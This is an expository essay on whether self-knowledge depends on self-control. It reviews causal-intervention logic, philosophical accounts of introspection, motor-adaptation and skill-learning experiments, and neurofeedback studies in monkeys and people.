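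The researchers knew better because they had decided how warm he would be. A student who saw only one version would dislike both the man and his accent, whichever dislike had caused the other. Watching more interviews might not have helped her, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that one mental state, X, causes another, Y. X occurs at random half the time, and Y matches it 80% of the time, meaning that both occur or neither does. Both states then occur together 40% of the time, neither occurs 40% of the time, and each occurs alone 10% of the time. These frequencies would be the same if Y caused X by the same rule, so nobody could tell the two possibilities apart by recording how often the states occur.

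Suppose someone sets X to 1, making X occur regardless of anything else. If X causes Y, Y will occur 80% of the time. If Y causes X, Y will still occur 50% of the time, because forcing X does nothing to Y. A third state, Z, might also cause both, and X and Y will agree 80% of the time if each independently matches Z about 89% of the time. Setting X would leave Y at 50% in this case too, so distinguishing it from the case in which Y causes X requires setting Y as well.

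| What causes what | X and Y agree when left alone | Y occurs after setting X to 1 | X occurs after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Z causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

If someone sets X once and Y occurs, the result favours "X causes Y" over "Y causes X" by only 1.6 to 1. If they set X ten times and Y occurs eight times, the ratio is about 7 to 1. So the experimenter needs to be able to set X repeatedly and to observe Y.

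A person who could turn her dislike of the teacher up and down at will could find out whether the dislike made his accent grate. This justifies step 2 better than authorship does, but only for knowledge of causes, since she would not need an experiment to know that she disliked him. The person who sets X also does not have to be the one who learns from it. The researchers discovered what had influenced the students, and the students could have read about it afterwards.

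Indirect control often works as well as direct control. A man who suspects that coffee makes him anxious can test this by giving it up on randomly chosen days, even if he cannot switch off his anxiety. A sufficiently detailed record might even make experiments unnecessary. If people could observe each step between seeing the teacher and disliking his accent, they might see which step led to which without changing any of them.

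### A common cause, and cases where control and knowledge separate

The table also applies to control and knowledge themselves, with X as control over a state and Y as knowledge of it. Step 2 requires knowledge to depend on control, as in the first row. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people who knew about position effects would try to overcome them, so that knowledge would lead to control, as in the second row. The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that knowledge does not always give control, because the lines still look unequal to someone who knows about the illusion, although she knows to check them with a ruler.

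In the third row, a single fact about how the mind is built prevents both control and knowledge. This may be true of the cyclist's circuits and Fodor's modules.

The best test would be to give people control over a state they know nothing about and see whether they come to know it. Researchers can't yet do this for every state, so exceptions to the pattern are the next best evidence.

People know when they have a pain or an itch, even though they can't switch it off. This doesn't count against the authorship explanation, which covers only attitudes. A man with a bad back may need an experiment to find out whether his office chair is to blame, but he doesn't need one to know that he is in pain. The common-cause explanation has to allow for a mind with a connection that carries pain to judgment and speech, but none that lets an intention turn the pain off.

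Trained brain activity is an exception of the opposite kind. In experiments on decoded neurofeedback, people have learned to produce particular patterns of brain activity without knowing what the patterns represented, which counts against the idea that control is enough for knowledge. A defender of step 2 could object that training gives only indirect control, and that people who could change the pattern just by intending to would know what it was. But people can raise an arm just by intending to, and they learn nothing about their motor neurons by doing so.

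These cases also show that the experimental explanation requires two connections, one for changing a state and another for observing what follows. A person with only the first can control the state without learning what changing it does. In the neurofeedback experiments, people could observe little more than a score.

### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers nearly reverses Moran's view of what people know best. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people learn their own thoughts through the same mental faculty they use to learn other people's. This faculty receives sensory information, including pains, mental images and inner speech, but it does not receive beliefs or decisions directly. If a woman says to herself "I'm leaving now", she has to interpret the words as she would a friend's, though she does it too quickly to notice. So on his account, people know sensations, which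 they do not author, more directly than their decisions, which they author but know by interpretation.

Kammerer and Frankish would still call this introspection, since their definition allows people to know their own minds by inference. If Carruthers is right, we should expect choice blindness, because the person holding the wrong photograph has new and misleading evidence about what she prefers. His view could also explain the advantage that people choosing homes had over their observers. Someone who keeps thinking "too small" while she looks at homes has heard something no observer has, and she can draw conclusions from it.

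Morris and colleagues suggested an experiment that could help settle the matter. Subtle visual cues can change how people make such choices, in ways that would be hard to guess. If people could accurately report such a change, their general theories about themselves would not explain their accuracy. Carruthers could still reply that the cues had also changed people's inner speech, so the researchers would need to find out what people had been saying to themselves.

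If he is right, control could help a little with self-knowledge, because people can say things to themselves whenever they like, and this gives them more to interpret. Saying these things would not give them control over the belief or decision they are trying to find out about.

### Moods with sliders

In *Sliders*, Mandik imagines a future in which brain implants display people's moods as numbers and let them change the numbers by an act of will. A man who feels sad calls up a line in his visual field, sees that he is at 40 on a scale from 1 to 100, and moves himself up to 60. Before asking for a pay rise, he can raise his courage to 70, find that this makes him too cocky, and settle on 67.

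These people can deliberately reconfigure their moods, if the implant counts as part of the person. They also know their moods more precisely than anyone does now. The sliders both show a mood and change it, and the precise knowledge comes from the display. Someone who had only the display would still know that he was at 40. If he had only the control, he could cheer himself up, but he would have to judge his mood by how he felt, as people do already.

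With both, he could run the experiments in the table. He could raise his courage on randomly chosen days and see whether he told fewer lies. That would teach him about causes that ordinary introspection leaves obscure, as long as the change did not also affect his judgment. Turning up a slider for confidence might make him more certain of whatever he already believed about himself. In Mandik's story, users who commit terrible crimes first turn down their revulsion, so they choose the next setting after the last one has already changed them.

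Later in the story, hackers split each slider into four finer ones and then split those again, until ordinary language has no names for them. Eleven rounds of splitting would turn one slider into more than four million. A user could move any of these without having a word for what had changed, and there would be too many combinations to try them all. He also cannot tell from the number on a slider which neurons the implant is stimulating. The implants also send information to governments and companies, which can change them remotely, so users have a new layer of machinery that they neither understand nor control. Hofstadter's LISP program had a similar problem, since it could rewrite itself only by using an interpreter that it did not rewrite.

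Mandik's narrator, who has lost his family to the technology, concludes that "self-knowledge makes sense only alongside self-determination". He argues that natural selection does not favour self-knowledge that makes no difference to what an animal does. This could explain why people have some access to their temptations but none to their synapses. An ancestor who noticed that he was losing his temper could walk away, but noticing a stronger synapse would not have helped him. However, like Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection, this argument connects knowledge with control over behaviour, not over the anger itself.

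### What is left of step 2

Step 2 is false for the content of a mind, because people know about pains that they cannot stop and beliefs that they cannot change at will. Moran's account supports a narrower claim: if an attitude does not respond to a person's reasons, she cannot find out about it by making up her mind and has to rely on evidence, as an observer would. Even this claim requires Carruthers to be wrong, since on his view people always need evidence of some kind to know what they believe, including when they have just formed the belief.

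A more useful version of the claim holds for processes. A person who cannot vary one part of a process while leaving the rest alone often cannot tell which part is causing which. This explains the students' mistake about the teacher's accent quite well. But the limit does not apply to all knowledge of processes, since the people choosing homes knew a good deal about what had mattered to them without experimenting on themselves. Other people can also help by doing the experiments and reporting the results.

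The pattern in step 2 does hold for implementation in people, who can't change particular synapses by intending to and can't tell from the inside what those synapses are doing. Morris and colleagues thought it unlikely that their participants had access even to lower-level details of how they had decided, such as how the evidence for each option built up over time. But the pattern is weak evidence that people lack the knowledge because they lack the control. The motor neuron case suggests that more control would not be enough, and Kammerer and Frankish's neuralist, who can read its own neural states, suggests that it might not be necessary. A common cause of both limits fits better, though the evidence for it is indirect. A cyclist who could strengthen any synapse she chose would still have to find out which ones to strengthen, and if she couldn't see what they did, she would have to try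 them and check whether she could still balance.

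## Why people must practise what they already understand: experiments since 1962

Practice changes a cyclist's synapses without her having to know which ones to change. It can even work for someone who doesn't remember practising. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards the man, whom researchers called H.M., could form almost no new memories of events. Brenda Milner, a psychologist who studied him, reported in 1962 that he could still learn to trace a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. His errors decreased over three days, and he kept much of each day's improvement until the next, although he didn't remember having done the task.

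According to the review *Learning to remember*, researchers did not see the full significance of this at first because they considered memory for movements a special, less cognitive kind. Cohen and Squire (1980) found the same pattern in a task that involved little movement. Patients with amnesia read groups of three words in mirror writing. They got faster at the same rate as other people and were still fast about three months later. But the other people gained more when the same words came up again, because they remembered them. Cohen and Squire concluded that the brain handles skills separately from facts and events. Psychologists now call knowledge of skills procedural knowledge, which people show in performance but may be unable to state.

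Amnesia shows that a skill can outlast any memory of acquiring it, but it is weaker evidence about what the learner was aware of while acquiring it. H.M. understood his instructions and could see his mistakes. He might have worked out a rule, such as pushing the pencil away when he wanted it to come closer, used it for ten minutes and then forgotten it.

### Learning a sequence without noticing it

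Nissen and Bullemer (1987) tested whether people could learn without being aware that they were learning. A light came on in one of four positions, and the person pressed the key below it as fast as possible. For some people, the lights kept repeating a sequence of ten positions, D-B-C-A-C-B-D-C-B-A, where A to D are the positions from left to right. These people became much faster than people who saw the lights in random order. Most people with normal memories noticed that something was repeating. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, did not notice, but they got faster too.

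Shanks and St. John (1994) objected that experiments of this kind often used poor tests of awareness. They argued that a test must cover the knowledge that improved the person's performance and be as sensitive as the measure of performance. In Nissen and Bullemer's sequence, for example, B follows C two times out of three. Someone who has noticed only this can get ready to press B whenever she sees C, which will make her faster. If the experimenter asks her whether the lights followed a repeating sequence, she may honestly say no, even though she was conscious of the pattern that helped her. Sensitivity matters because hundreds of key presses can reveal a slight expectation that one interview question would miss. Ericsson and Simon had criticised Nisbett and Wilson's questions to shoppers on similar grounds.

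The objection shows only that the tests could not rule out that people were aware of what they had learned. A more convincing experiment would make a person's automatic learning conflict with what she is trying to do. If the learning made her fail at her own task, researchers would not need an interview to show that she had not intended to learn it.

### A strategy that works and then fails

In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) had people turn their wrists to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart in a ring. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise, so that a movement straight up sent the cursor to the upper left. Psychologists call this a visuomotor rotation. People who get no advice about a rotation miss badly at first and gradually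 improve. Much of the improvement comes from implicit adaptation, an automatic correction driven by error that continues whatever the person intends.

One group made two movements with the rotation and missed by about 45 degrees. The experimenters then explained exactly what they had done and told people to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise. Errors immediately fell to nearly zero. But as people kept using the strategy, the cursor drifted away from the proper target and towards the one they were aiming at.

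Two kinds of error explain the drift. Target error is the distance between the target and the cursor, and the strategy removed it. Sensory prediction error is the difference between what the brain expects to see after a movement and what the person sees. Someone who aims at the neighbouring target makes a movement that would normally send the cursor there. When the cursor goes to the proper target instead, she has succeeded, but the part of her brain that predicts the results of movements registers an error of 45 degrees.

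A one-line rule is enough to show what follows. Let x be the adaptation so far, in degrees clockwise. After each movement, the person keeps 98% of x and adds 2% of the gap between where she aimed and where the cursor went:

xₙ₊₁ = 0.98xₙ + 0.02(45 − xₙ)

The table shows illustrative results from a simulation, not experimental data, for someone who keeps aiming at the neighbouring target. Directions are in degrees clockwise from the proper target.

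| Movement | Aim | Adaptation | Direction of hand | Direction of cursor | Gap between aim and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.9 | 45.9 | 0.9 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 45 | 1.8 | 46.8 | 1.8 | 43.2 |
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 51.9 | 6.9 | 38.1 |
| 20 | 45 | 12.1 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 32.9 |
| 40 | 45 | 17.9 | 62.9 | 17.9 | 27.1 |
| 80 | 45 | 21.6 | 66.6 | 21.6 | 23.4 |

On the first movement the cursor hits the target. The 45-degree gap then adds 0.9 degrees of adaptation, so on the second movement her hand goes too far clockwise and the cursor misses by 0.9 degrees. Each further movement shrinks the gap between aim and cursor and makes the miss larger. Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, fitted a rule of the same form to a later experiment. The 98% used here is close to their estimate, but the 2% is about four times as large as theirs,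 which makes the drift easier to see.

The aim does not appear in the rule. If she aims at angle a, her hand goes to a + x and the rotation sends the cursor to a + x − 45, so the gap between aim and cursor is 45 − x for any a. She can bring the cursor back to the target by aiming closer to it (at 33 degrees instead of 45 on the twentieth movement), but the adaptation will continue as before.

Mazzoni and Krakauer checked that people had adapted by telling them to drop the strategy and aim at the proper target while the rotation was still on. Their error averaged 19 degrees, rather than the 45 expected if only their aim had changed. After the experimenters turned the rotation off and said so, people kept missing in the opposite direction for many movements. When the same people aimed at the neighbouring target without any rotation, they showed no such aftereffect and could stop aiming there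 within one movement.

In interviews afterwards, the participants all described their frustration at getting worse, and none had realised that the cursor was getting closer to the neighbouring target. Mazzoni and Krakauer acknowledged the doubts about interviews as tests of awareness, but argued that people who had been deliberately reducing their errors around the neighbouring target would not have been surprised to miss the proper one. This is a good answer to Shanks and St. John, at least on intention, because the learning worked against what people were trying to do.

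The evidence that strategy has no effect on adaptation is weaker. Over the first 24 movements, the group with the strategy adapted about as fast as a group without one, but the two groups had only 18 people in total, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Later, the group without the strategy adapted more. The review *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* also describes an experiment by Benson and colleagues in which using a strategy reduced implicit learning, an effect the simple rule leaves out.

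People can also counteract the drift. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011), Taylor and Ivry had people continue the task for longer. After about 100 movements the errors began to shrink, and eventually the cursor was hitting the target again. People had apparently adjusted their aim to make up for an adaptation they could not stop.

### Asking people where they are aiming

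People should be able to report an adjustment of that kind. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, put a ring of 63 numbered landmarks around the screen and had 30 people say, before each of 320 movements, which number they were going to aim at. Nobody told them about the 45-degree rotation or how to deal with it. The researchers subtracted the reported aim from the hand's actual direction and treated the difference as implicit adaptation.

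At first people changed their aim often and by large amounts, as if trying things out, and they were more likely to change it after a miss. The remainder after subtracting their reported aim grew slowly and fairly steadily. This suggests that the reports reflected what people were really doing, because subtracting reports that had little to do with it should have left something as erratic as the reports.

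The researchers also checked the remainder against the aftereffect, which they measured by turning off the rotation, hiding the cursor and telling people to aim straight at the target. People who had seen the cursor throughout each movement had an estimated 32 degrees of adaptation by the end and an aftereffect of 26 degrees. For people who had seen it only at the end of each movement, the figures were 26 and 22 degrees. The gap of about 5 degrees may be due to adaptation fading quickly, even during a pause for instructions. The two measures matched much less well for individuals, with a correlation of 0.36. So the method works reasonably well for groups, but one person's report can't be taken as an exact measure of where she intended to aim.

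Two other groups did the task without landmarks or reports. By the end they hit the target about as well, but their aftereffects were also well short of 45 degrees. They must also have been aiming away from the target, though no one had suggested it. A substantial part of what researchers had measured with this task was therefore people deciding where to aim, even though the task had long been treated as a standard example of unconscious learning.

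### Told to ignore the cursor

People in all these experiments wanted the cursor to reach the target, so some of their adaptation might have come from wanting to do well. In *Characteristics of Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Revealed by Task-irrelevant Clamped Feedback*, Morehead, Taylor and colleagues (2017) removed that motive. Participants moved a hand they could not see towards a target. The cursor moved outwards when the hand did, but always 45 degrees away from the target, wherever the hand went. The experimenters explained that nobody could steer this "clamped" cursor and told people to ignore it and move the hand straight to the target.

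Over 240 movements, the first group's hands drifted about 15 degrees in the direction opposite to the cursor. When the cursor disappeared, the aftereffect was 14.6 degrees. A second group, also told to ignore the cursor, saw an ordinary rotation and had an aftereffect of 14.1 degrees. A third group tried to compensate for the rotation and had an aftereffect of 12.3 degrees. With ten people in each group, these differences could have arisen by chance. When the experimenters let the cursor show where the hand was going, everyone in the first group was surprised to find that it had not been going to the target.

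This is a very direct test of whether an intention can switch learning off. People adapted even though they knew about the trick, had nothing to gain from adapting and were trying to do something incompatible with it. However, they had been told to ignore the cursor, not to prevent the adaptation. Someone who knew that her hand would drift could aim slightly the other way, but as in the earlier experiments, this would correct the result and leave the learning in place.

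When the cursor is clamped, the gap never shrinks, however much the hand moves, so people keep adapting until they forget as much as they learn. Liddy and colleagues estimated that, over every four movements, people adapting to a 45-degree clamp learned 2% of the gap, or 0.9 degrees, and forgot about 8% of what they had already learned. At these rates, learning and forgetting balance at around 11 degrees. The group used for the estimates had reached 10.7 degrees after 160 movements.

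However, the rule fails when the size of the error varies a lot. It implies that a clamp of 95 degrees would cause almost 13 times as much adaptation as one of 7.5 degrees. Morehead and colleagues found no clear difference between clamps anywhere in that range, and none of the usual drift at 135 or 175 degrees. The brain seems to make roughly the same correction for any error it treats as its own, at least above a certain size. They also tested ten patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The patients' hands drifted about 5 degrees, compared with 12 for healthy people of the same age, which suggests that the adaptation depends on the cerebellum.

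### What experience and effort can change

Knowing in advance what to do helps people at first. Wang, Bao and Tays (2019), in *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*, had people reach towards imaginary targets, then rotated their visual feedback by 30 degrees in a second task. People who were told that the same strategy would work for both tasks started the second one better, but they still had to adapt gradually. Those who were not told gained nothing from the first task.

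Repeating the experience also affects the two kinds of learning differently. In *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects* (2021), Avraham and colleagues found that people learned faster the second time they met a rotation, but only because they changed their aim more quickly. Their implicit adaptation was weaker than the first time. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021), Wilterson and Taylor found that even over five consecutive days of training, implicit adaptation levelled off and did not take over from deliberate aiming.

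These limits make H.M.'s mirror drawing harder to explain. He couldn't have remembered a strategy from one day to the next, yet implicit adaptation alone seems too limited to teach someone to draw in a mirror. Other kinds of automatic learning may have helped him. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* argues that implicit adaptation itself consists of several processes.

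Recent work suggests that a person can influence implicit adaptation without being able to switch it on or off. Liddy and colleagues had people reach for targets while a clamped cursor moved 45 degrees off target and a stream of coloured letters flashed on the screen. One group ignored the letters, a second counted certain ones, and a third counted them and heard after each trial whether the count was right. The third group adapted most, reaching 14.0 degrees by the end, compared with 11.2 for the second group and 10.7 for the first, although competing demands on attention might have been expected to reduce learning.

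The researchers think that the extra task kept people alert and that alertness made the brain respond more strongly to errors. They did not measure alertness, and they tested the third group in a separate experiment, without assigning people to it at random. They estimate a 93% probability that the third group really adapted more than the first by the end. If they are right, people could increase their own adaptation by taking on an absorbing task. This control would be indirect, like choosing to take lessons, and would not let them decide what the adaptation did.

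Whether people can feel themselves adapting is less settled. The preprint *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (Evans, Taylor and Landy, 2025) used a clamped cursor whose direction swung slowly from side to side by up to 10 degrees, completing a cycle every 20 movements. People's hands drifted back and forth in the same rhythm. In one session, participants also showed where they thought their unseen hand had gone, and those judgments followed the rhythm too. Their confidence in the judgments followed it in only about half of the participants.

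So people in these experiments may have been partly aware that their hands were drifting. But their judgments could have varied along with the adaptation even if they didn't notice the drift, since the cursor was swinging in the same rhythm and could have affected both. Even someone who felt her hand go a little to the right would have learned only about the result. She would still not know how her mind had produced it, because she would not know that her brain had compared a prediction with what she saw and corrected the next movement.

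### How instructions turn into skill

Adaptation adjusts a movement that a person can already make. It does not explain how somebody who at first follows instructions slowly can later carry them out without thinking. In 1982, John Anderson proposed an explanation that he called knowledge compilation. In his theory, a beginner stores the instructions as facts. She uses general rules she already has to retrieve the facts one at a time and work out what to do next, much as the interpreter in Hofstadter's example reads a LISP program and carries out its instructions. This is slow and takes up a lot of short-term memory.

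Practice builds new rules that do the task directly, and Anderson described two ways this happens. In composition, steps that regularly follow one another combine into a single step. In proceduralization, the facts become part of the rule, so a person no longer has to retrieve them. Suppose a woman learns that the code for a door is 4719. At first she recalls the code, finds the first digit, presses it, and then looks for the second. Composition gives her one rule for pressing any four digits in a row. Proceduralization gives her a rule for pressing 4719 at this door. If a friend asks for the code a year later, she may have to imagine the keypad and watch where her finger goes.

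According to the theory, even people who understand the instructions perfectly have to practise, because only carrying out the steps creates the rules. Skill can also be hard to report, on this theory, because a compiled rule produces the action without first producing a fact that the person could state. The person no longer uses the original instructions and may gradually forget them.

Compilation and adaptation therefore make practice necessary for different reasons. Compilation speeds up something the learner already knows and does intentionally. Adaptation, as Mazzoni and Krakauer showed, can begin with the first movement and work against the instructions. A new cyclist probably needs both. She can start with the advice to steer towards the lean, and practice may turn it into a rapid habit, while adaptation uses her errors to adjust how far she turns the handlebars. She may also learn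 something the advice left out. Liddy and colleagues point out that cyclists entering a turn first steer slightly the opposite way, and that many don't know they do it.

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found a similar gap in what skilled golfers could report. In experiments published in 2001, experienced golfers and beginners took a series of putts, then described how to putt in general and everything they could remember about their last putt. The experienced golfers wrote more than the beginners about putting in general, but less about their last putt. Beilock and Carr called this "expertise-induced amnesia". The experienced golfers remembered much more when they had to use a strange putter with a bent, weighted shaft.

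The strange putter probably made the experts attend to their movements again. That fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they have attended to, and it means the experts' poor memory was not a fixed property of their skill. Their general descriptions of putting are harder to interpret, because they could have come from years of watching their own putting or from coaches and magazines. If they came from coaches and magazines, an outsider who had read the same magazines would describe putting just as well.

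If skilled people don't normally attend to the steps of what they do, making them attend might harm their performance. Beilock, Carr and two colleagues tested this in 2002. Experienced golfers putted less accurately when they had to monitor their swing and say "stop" as it finished than when they had to listen for a particular tone. Skilled footballers using their stronger foot dribbled more slowly when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. With their weaker foot, they did better when they paid attention to the foot, as beginners did with either foot.

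Anderson's theory can account for these results. Attention to the steps breaks up a compiled sequence and makes the expert work more like a beginner, which improves performance only when there is little compiled skill to break up. This explanation also suggests a trade-off for anyone who wants to study her own skill while using it, because observing the skill changes it, as Minsky worried. In these experiments, the researchers could measure the size of that change.

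### Whether skill is also a kind of knowledge

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn a broader conclusion from all this, that skill does not depend on knowing facts. Hubert Dreyfus compared rules to training wheels, which a rider eventually has to take off. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that this is a mistake. Krakauer had helped to show that adaptation can override a strategy, so he was unlikely to underestimate automatic learning.

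Stanley and Krakauer start with what people ordinarily count as a skill. A skilled person can choose whether to use it and can even perform badly on purpose, like Gilbert Ryle's clown, who trips and tumbles when he means to. Aristotle had already noticed that deliberate mistakes are a mark of skill. Perception is different, since nobody who sees a table in good light can decide not to believe it is there. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that skilled action is intentional and requires knowing certain facts, above all what to do to start the action.

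Stanley and Krakauer point out that experimenters had to explain the mirror task to H.M. each time, or he wouldn't have known what to do with the pencil. Although he couldn't remember the instructions, he became more precise at carrying out an action that the experimenters had helped him choose. Stanley and Krakauer call this precision "motor acuity" and compare improving it to getting better at seeing which way a line is tilted. In their view, H.M. gained acuity but could not acquire a motor skill, because a skill also requires knowledge that he could not retain.

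Some of this is a disagreement about the word "skill". Dreyfus could accept everything that Milner observed and say that what H.M. acquired was enough to count as a skill. But the disagreement also involves a factual claim, that learning a movement normally includes choosing the right action as well as performing it more precisely. The reaching experiments support it. In Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry's study, much of people's success came from choices they could report, not just from their hands adapting. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, a philosophical paper, likewise takes the experiments to show that conscious reasoning contributes even to basic motor learning.

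Stanley and Krakauer say that whether someone can state a fact has no bearing on whether she knows it, so their view could be entirely correct even if skilled people cannot explain their skills. On their account, a cyclist who always starts a turn correctly may know what to do even if she sincerely denies that she first steers away from the turn.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing while they do it, and perform well. She doubts that the experiments on attention show otherwise, because they asked people to attend to odd things. A footballer doesn't need to know which side of her foot last touched the ball, so keeping track of it may harm her dribbling simply by distracting her. A fairer test would let experts attend to whatever they normally find helpful. This criticism of the experiments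 seems right, but it supports conscious access mainly to the parts of a skill that experts have learned to attend to. Nobody in Morehead's study had learned to attend to implicit adaptation.

The most useful comparison for step 2 of the argument from missing control is between a person's aim and her adaptation. She can change her aim at will and say what it is, but she cannot stop the adaptation by intending to and, as far as anyone has shown, cannot say how it works. This fits the claim that knowledge depends on control, but a common cause would explain it just as well. Giving people direct control over their adaptation would help to tell the two explanations apart, but nobody has done this yet.

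People can control the conditions in which they learn. They can choose a task, decide how long to practise it and seek out errors to learn from, and their brains will change as a result. Similarly, a language model can write its own training examples, but the optimizer changes the weights. Someone who wanted to know how far she had adapted could also use the researchers' method. She could write down where she aimed, look up where her hand went, and subtract. She would learn something about her own brain, but in the same way as anyone else who had the two numbers.

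## What happens when people and animals are shown their own brain signals, 1969 to 2025

The learner could not learn anything about her individual neurons by subtracting her aim from the direction of her hand. Perhaps people cannot rewire themselves at will simply because they never see what their neurons are doing, just as someone throwing darts in the dark would not improve much. Researchers can test this with neurofeedback, in which they show a subject a score computed from its own neural activity and see whether it learns to change that activity.

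### Rewarding a single cell

In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz recorded single neurons in the motor cortex of awake monkeys, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. He rewarded the monkeys when a neuron fired quickly. The feedback loop works like this:

1. An electrode picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of one neuron, and the equipment counts them.
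2. The equipment turns the count into a sound or a visual display, so the monkey can tell when the rate goes up.
3. When the rate is high enough, the monkey gets a food pellet.
4. The neuron's rate rises and falls anyway as the monkey does one thing or another. Whatever its brain was doing just before the pellet arrived becomes more likely to happen again.
5. The rate therefore goes up more often, which earns more pellets and strengthens the habit.

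After several training sessions in which food depended on the activity of a single neuron, monkeys could raise the firing rate of newly found cells by 50 to 500%. A cell that had been firing 10 times a second would reach between 15 and 60. The monkeys did not have to know that they had neurons, let alone which one the electrode was recording. Food that arrived regardless of the cell's activity generally had no such effect. Monkeys could also learn to lower a cell's rate when pauses in its firing earned the reward.

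A monkey could raise a motor neuron's firing rate just by tensing its arm, which would be ordinary indirect control. Fetz and Finocchio tested for this in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity* (1971) by recording four arm muscles along with a neuron. They rewarded bursts of firing both with and without a requirement to keep the muscles quiet. Some neurons had been active together with particular muscles in several tasks, but the monkeys could fire these neurons while keeping the muscles quiet.

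The control can be specific. According to *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning*, monkeys have raised the firing rate of one neuron while lowering that of another recorded through the same electrode. In the 38 experiments of *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), two monkeys earned rewards for controlling a neuron on one side of the brain while researchers also recorded a neuron on the other side. The activity of both neurons changed when the task began, but as the monkey gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no further significant change.

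People can do something similar with their thoughts. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* reports an experiment in which 12 patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, an area involved in forming memories, saw two overlaid images, each 50% visible, and tried to make one of them fully visible. A computer adjusted the images according to the activity of four of the patient's neurons. Patients could raise the activity of the right neurons by concentrating on what the target image showed. They controlled the neurons by choosing what to think about, as anyone does when deciding to think of a song, and they could see from the display how well it was working.

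### Ninety neurons and ten dimensions

Fetz's monkeys had to control only one or two neurons, and the activity of the others was unconstrained. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used a brain-computer interface to study a task that depends on many neurons at once. The interface recorded 85 to 91 "units" in a monkey's motor cortex, each the spikes from one electrode, and converted their activity into cursor movement. The monkey had 7.5 seconds to move the cursor to one of eight targets to earn juice. As the Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) points out, scientists don't know how the brain converts activity into an ordinary movement. With an interface, they write the conversion rule, or mapping, themselves, so they know exactly which activity would succeed.

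The units' firing rates did not vary independently. For example, two neurons, A and B, might share an input that affects A twice as strongly as B. When A fires 20 times a second more than its average, B fires about 10 times more than its own, and when A falls 20 below, B falls about 10 below. Plotted against each other, their rates would lie close to a line. Their joint activity has only one dimension because a single number, the strength of the shared input, determines both rates.

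The table shows how three possible mappings would convert these neurons' firing rates into cursor movement. Rates are in spikes per second above or below average, and a positive result moves the cursor to the right.

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Original mapping: A + B | Reversed mapping: −(A + B) | Awkward mapping: A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +10 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| −20 | −10 | −30 | +30 | 0 |
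| +20 | −10 | +10 | −10 | +40 |

If the researchers switch to the reversed mapping, the monkey can still use its old patterns, but it has to use the one for left to go right. With the awkward mapping, neither usual pattern moves the cursor. The monkey has to raise A while lowering B, as in the bottom row, which the shared input never makes the neurons do. The mappings in the actual experiment were less extreme because Sadtler and colleagues avoided ones that looked too difficult to use.

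With about 90 units, the researchers found that about ten numbers captured most of the shared variation. They wrote this as u ≈ Λz + μ, where u lists the units' activities, μ lists their averages, z lists the ten numbers, and Λ is a table of how strongly each unit's activity depends on each number. In the example with two neurons, z is the strength of the shared input and Λ contains just 2 and 1. The researchers call the set of patterns that the ten numbers can produce the "intrinsic manifold", and think it reflects how the neurons are connected.

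The best estimate varied from 4 to 16 between days, averaging 9.8, so ten is not a fixed property of the motor cortex. The researchers said that the number probably depends on what the animal is doing. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* adds that most experiments use simple tasks, which may make neural activity look simpler than it is. A monkey that only moves a cursor around a flat screen may not show everything its motor cortex can do.

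Each day the monkeys began with a mapping they found easy. After 250 or 400 attempts, the researchers changed it without warning, and the monkeys then had 400 or 600 attempts to adjust. Some of the new mappings swapped the roles of the ten numbers, so a pattern that had pushed the cursor up might push it left. Others swapped the units before the computer calculated the ten numbers, so the monkey had to make its neurons vary together in new ways. In an account by NICHD, a US government health research institute, Sadtler compared the change to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

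The monkeys usually regained good control within a session when the new mapping kept to their existing patterns (42 sessions analyzed). When it required patterns outside them (54 sessions), they mostly remained bad at it. After a mapping that kept to existing patterns, they were briefly worse than before when the original mapping returned, like people who keep missing after experimenters turn off a rotation. They showed no such aftereffect after the other mappings, so they had probably learned little.

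Sadtler and colleagues tried to rule out other reasons why the mappings outside the existing patterns were harder to learn. They made sure that both types of mapping were equally difficult at first and required similar changes in individual neurons. There are 3,628,800 ways to rearrange ten numbers but more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to rearrange 90 units, so a monkey might have had far more possibilities to explore when it needed new patterns. For one of the two monkeys, the researchers therefore rearranged the units in groups, which gave both types of mapping the same number of possible rearrangements. That monkey still learned much less when it needed new patterns.

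This is strong evidence that a lack of feedback is not the whole problem. The monkeys could see the cursor equally well with both types of mapping and earned the same juice for success, but they could not produce new patterns in the time available.

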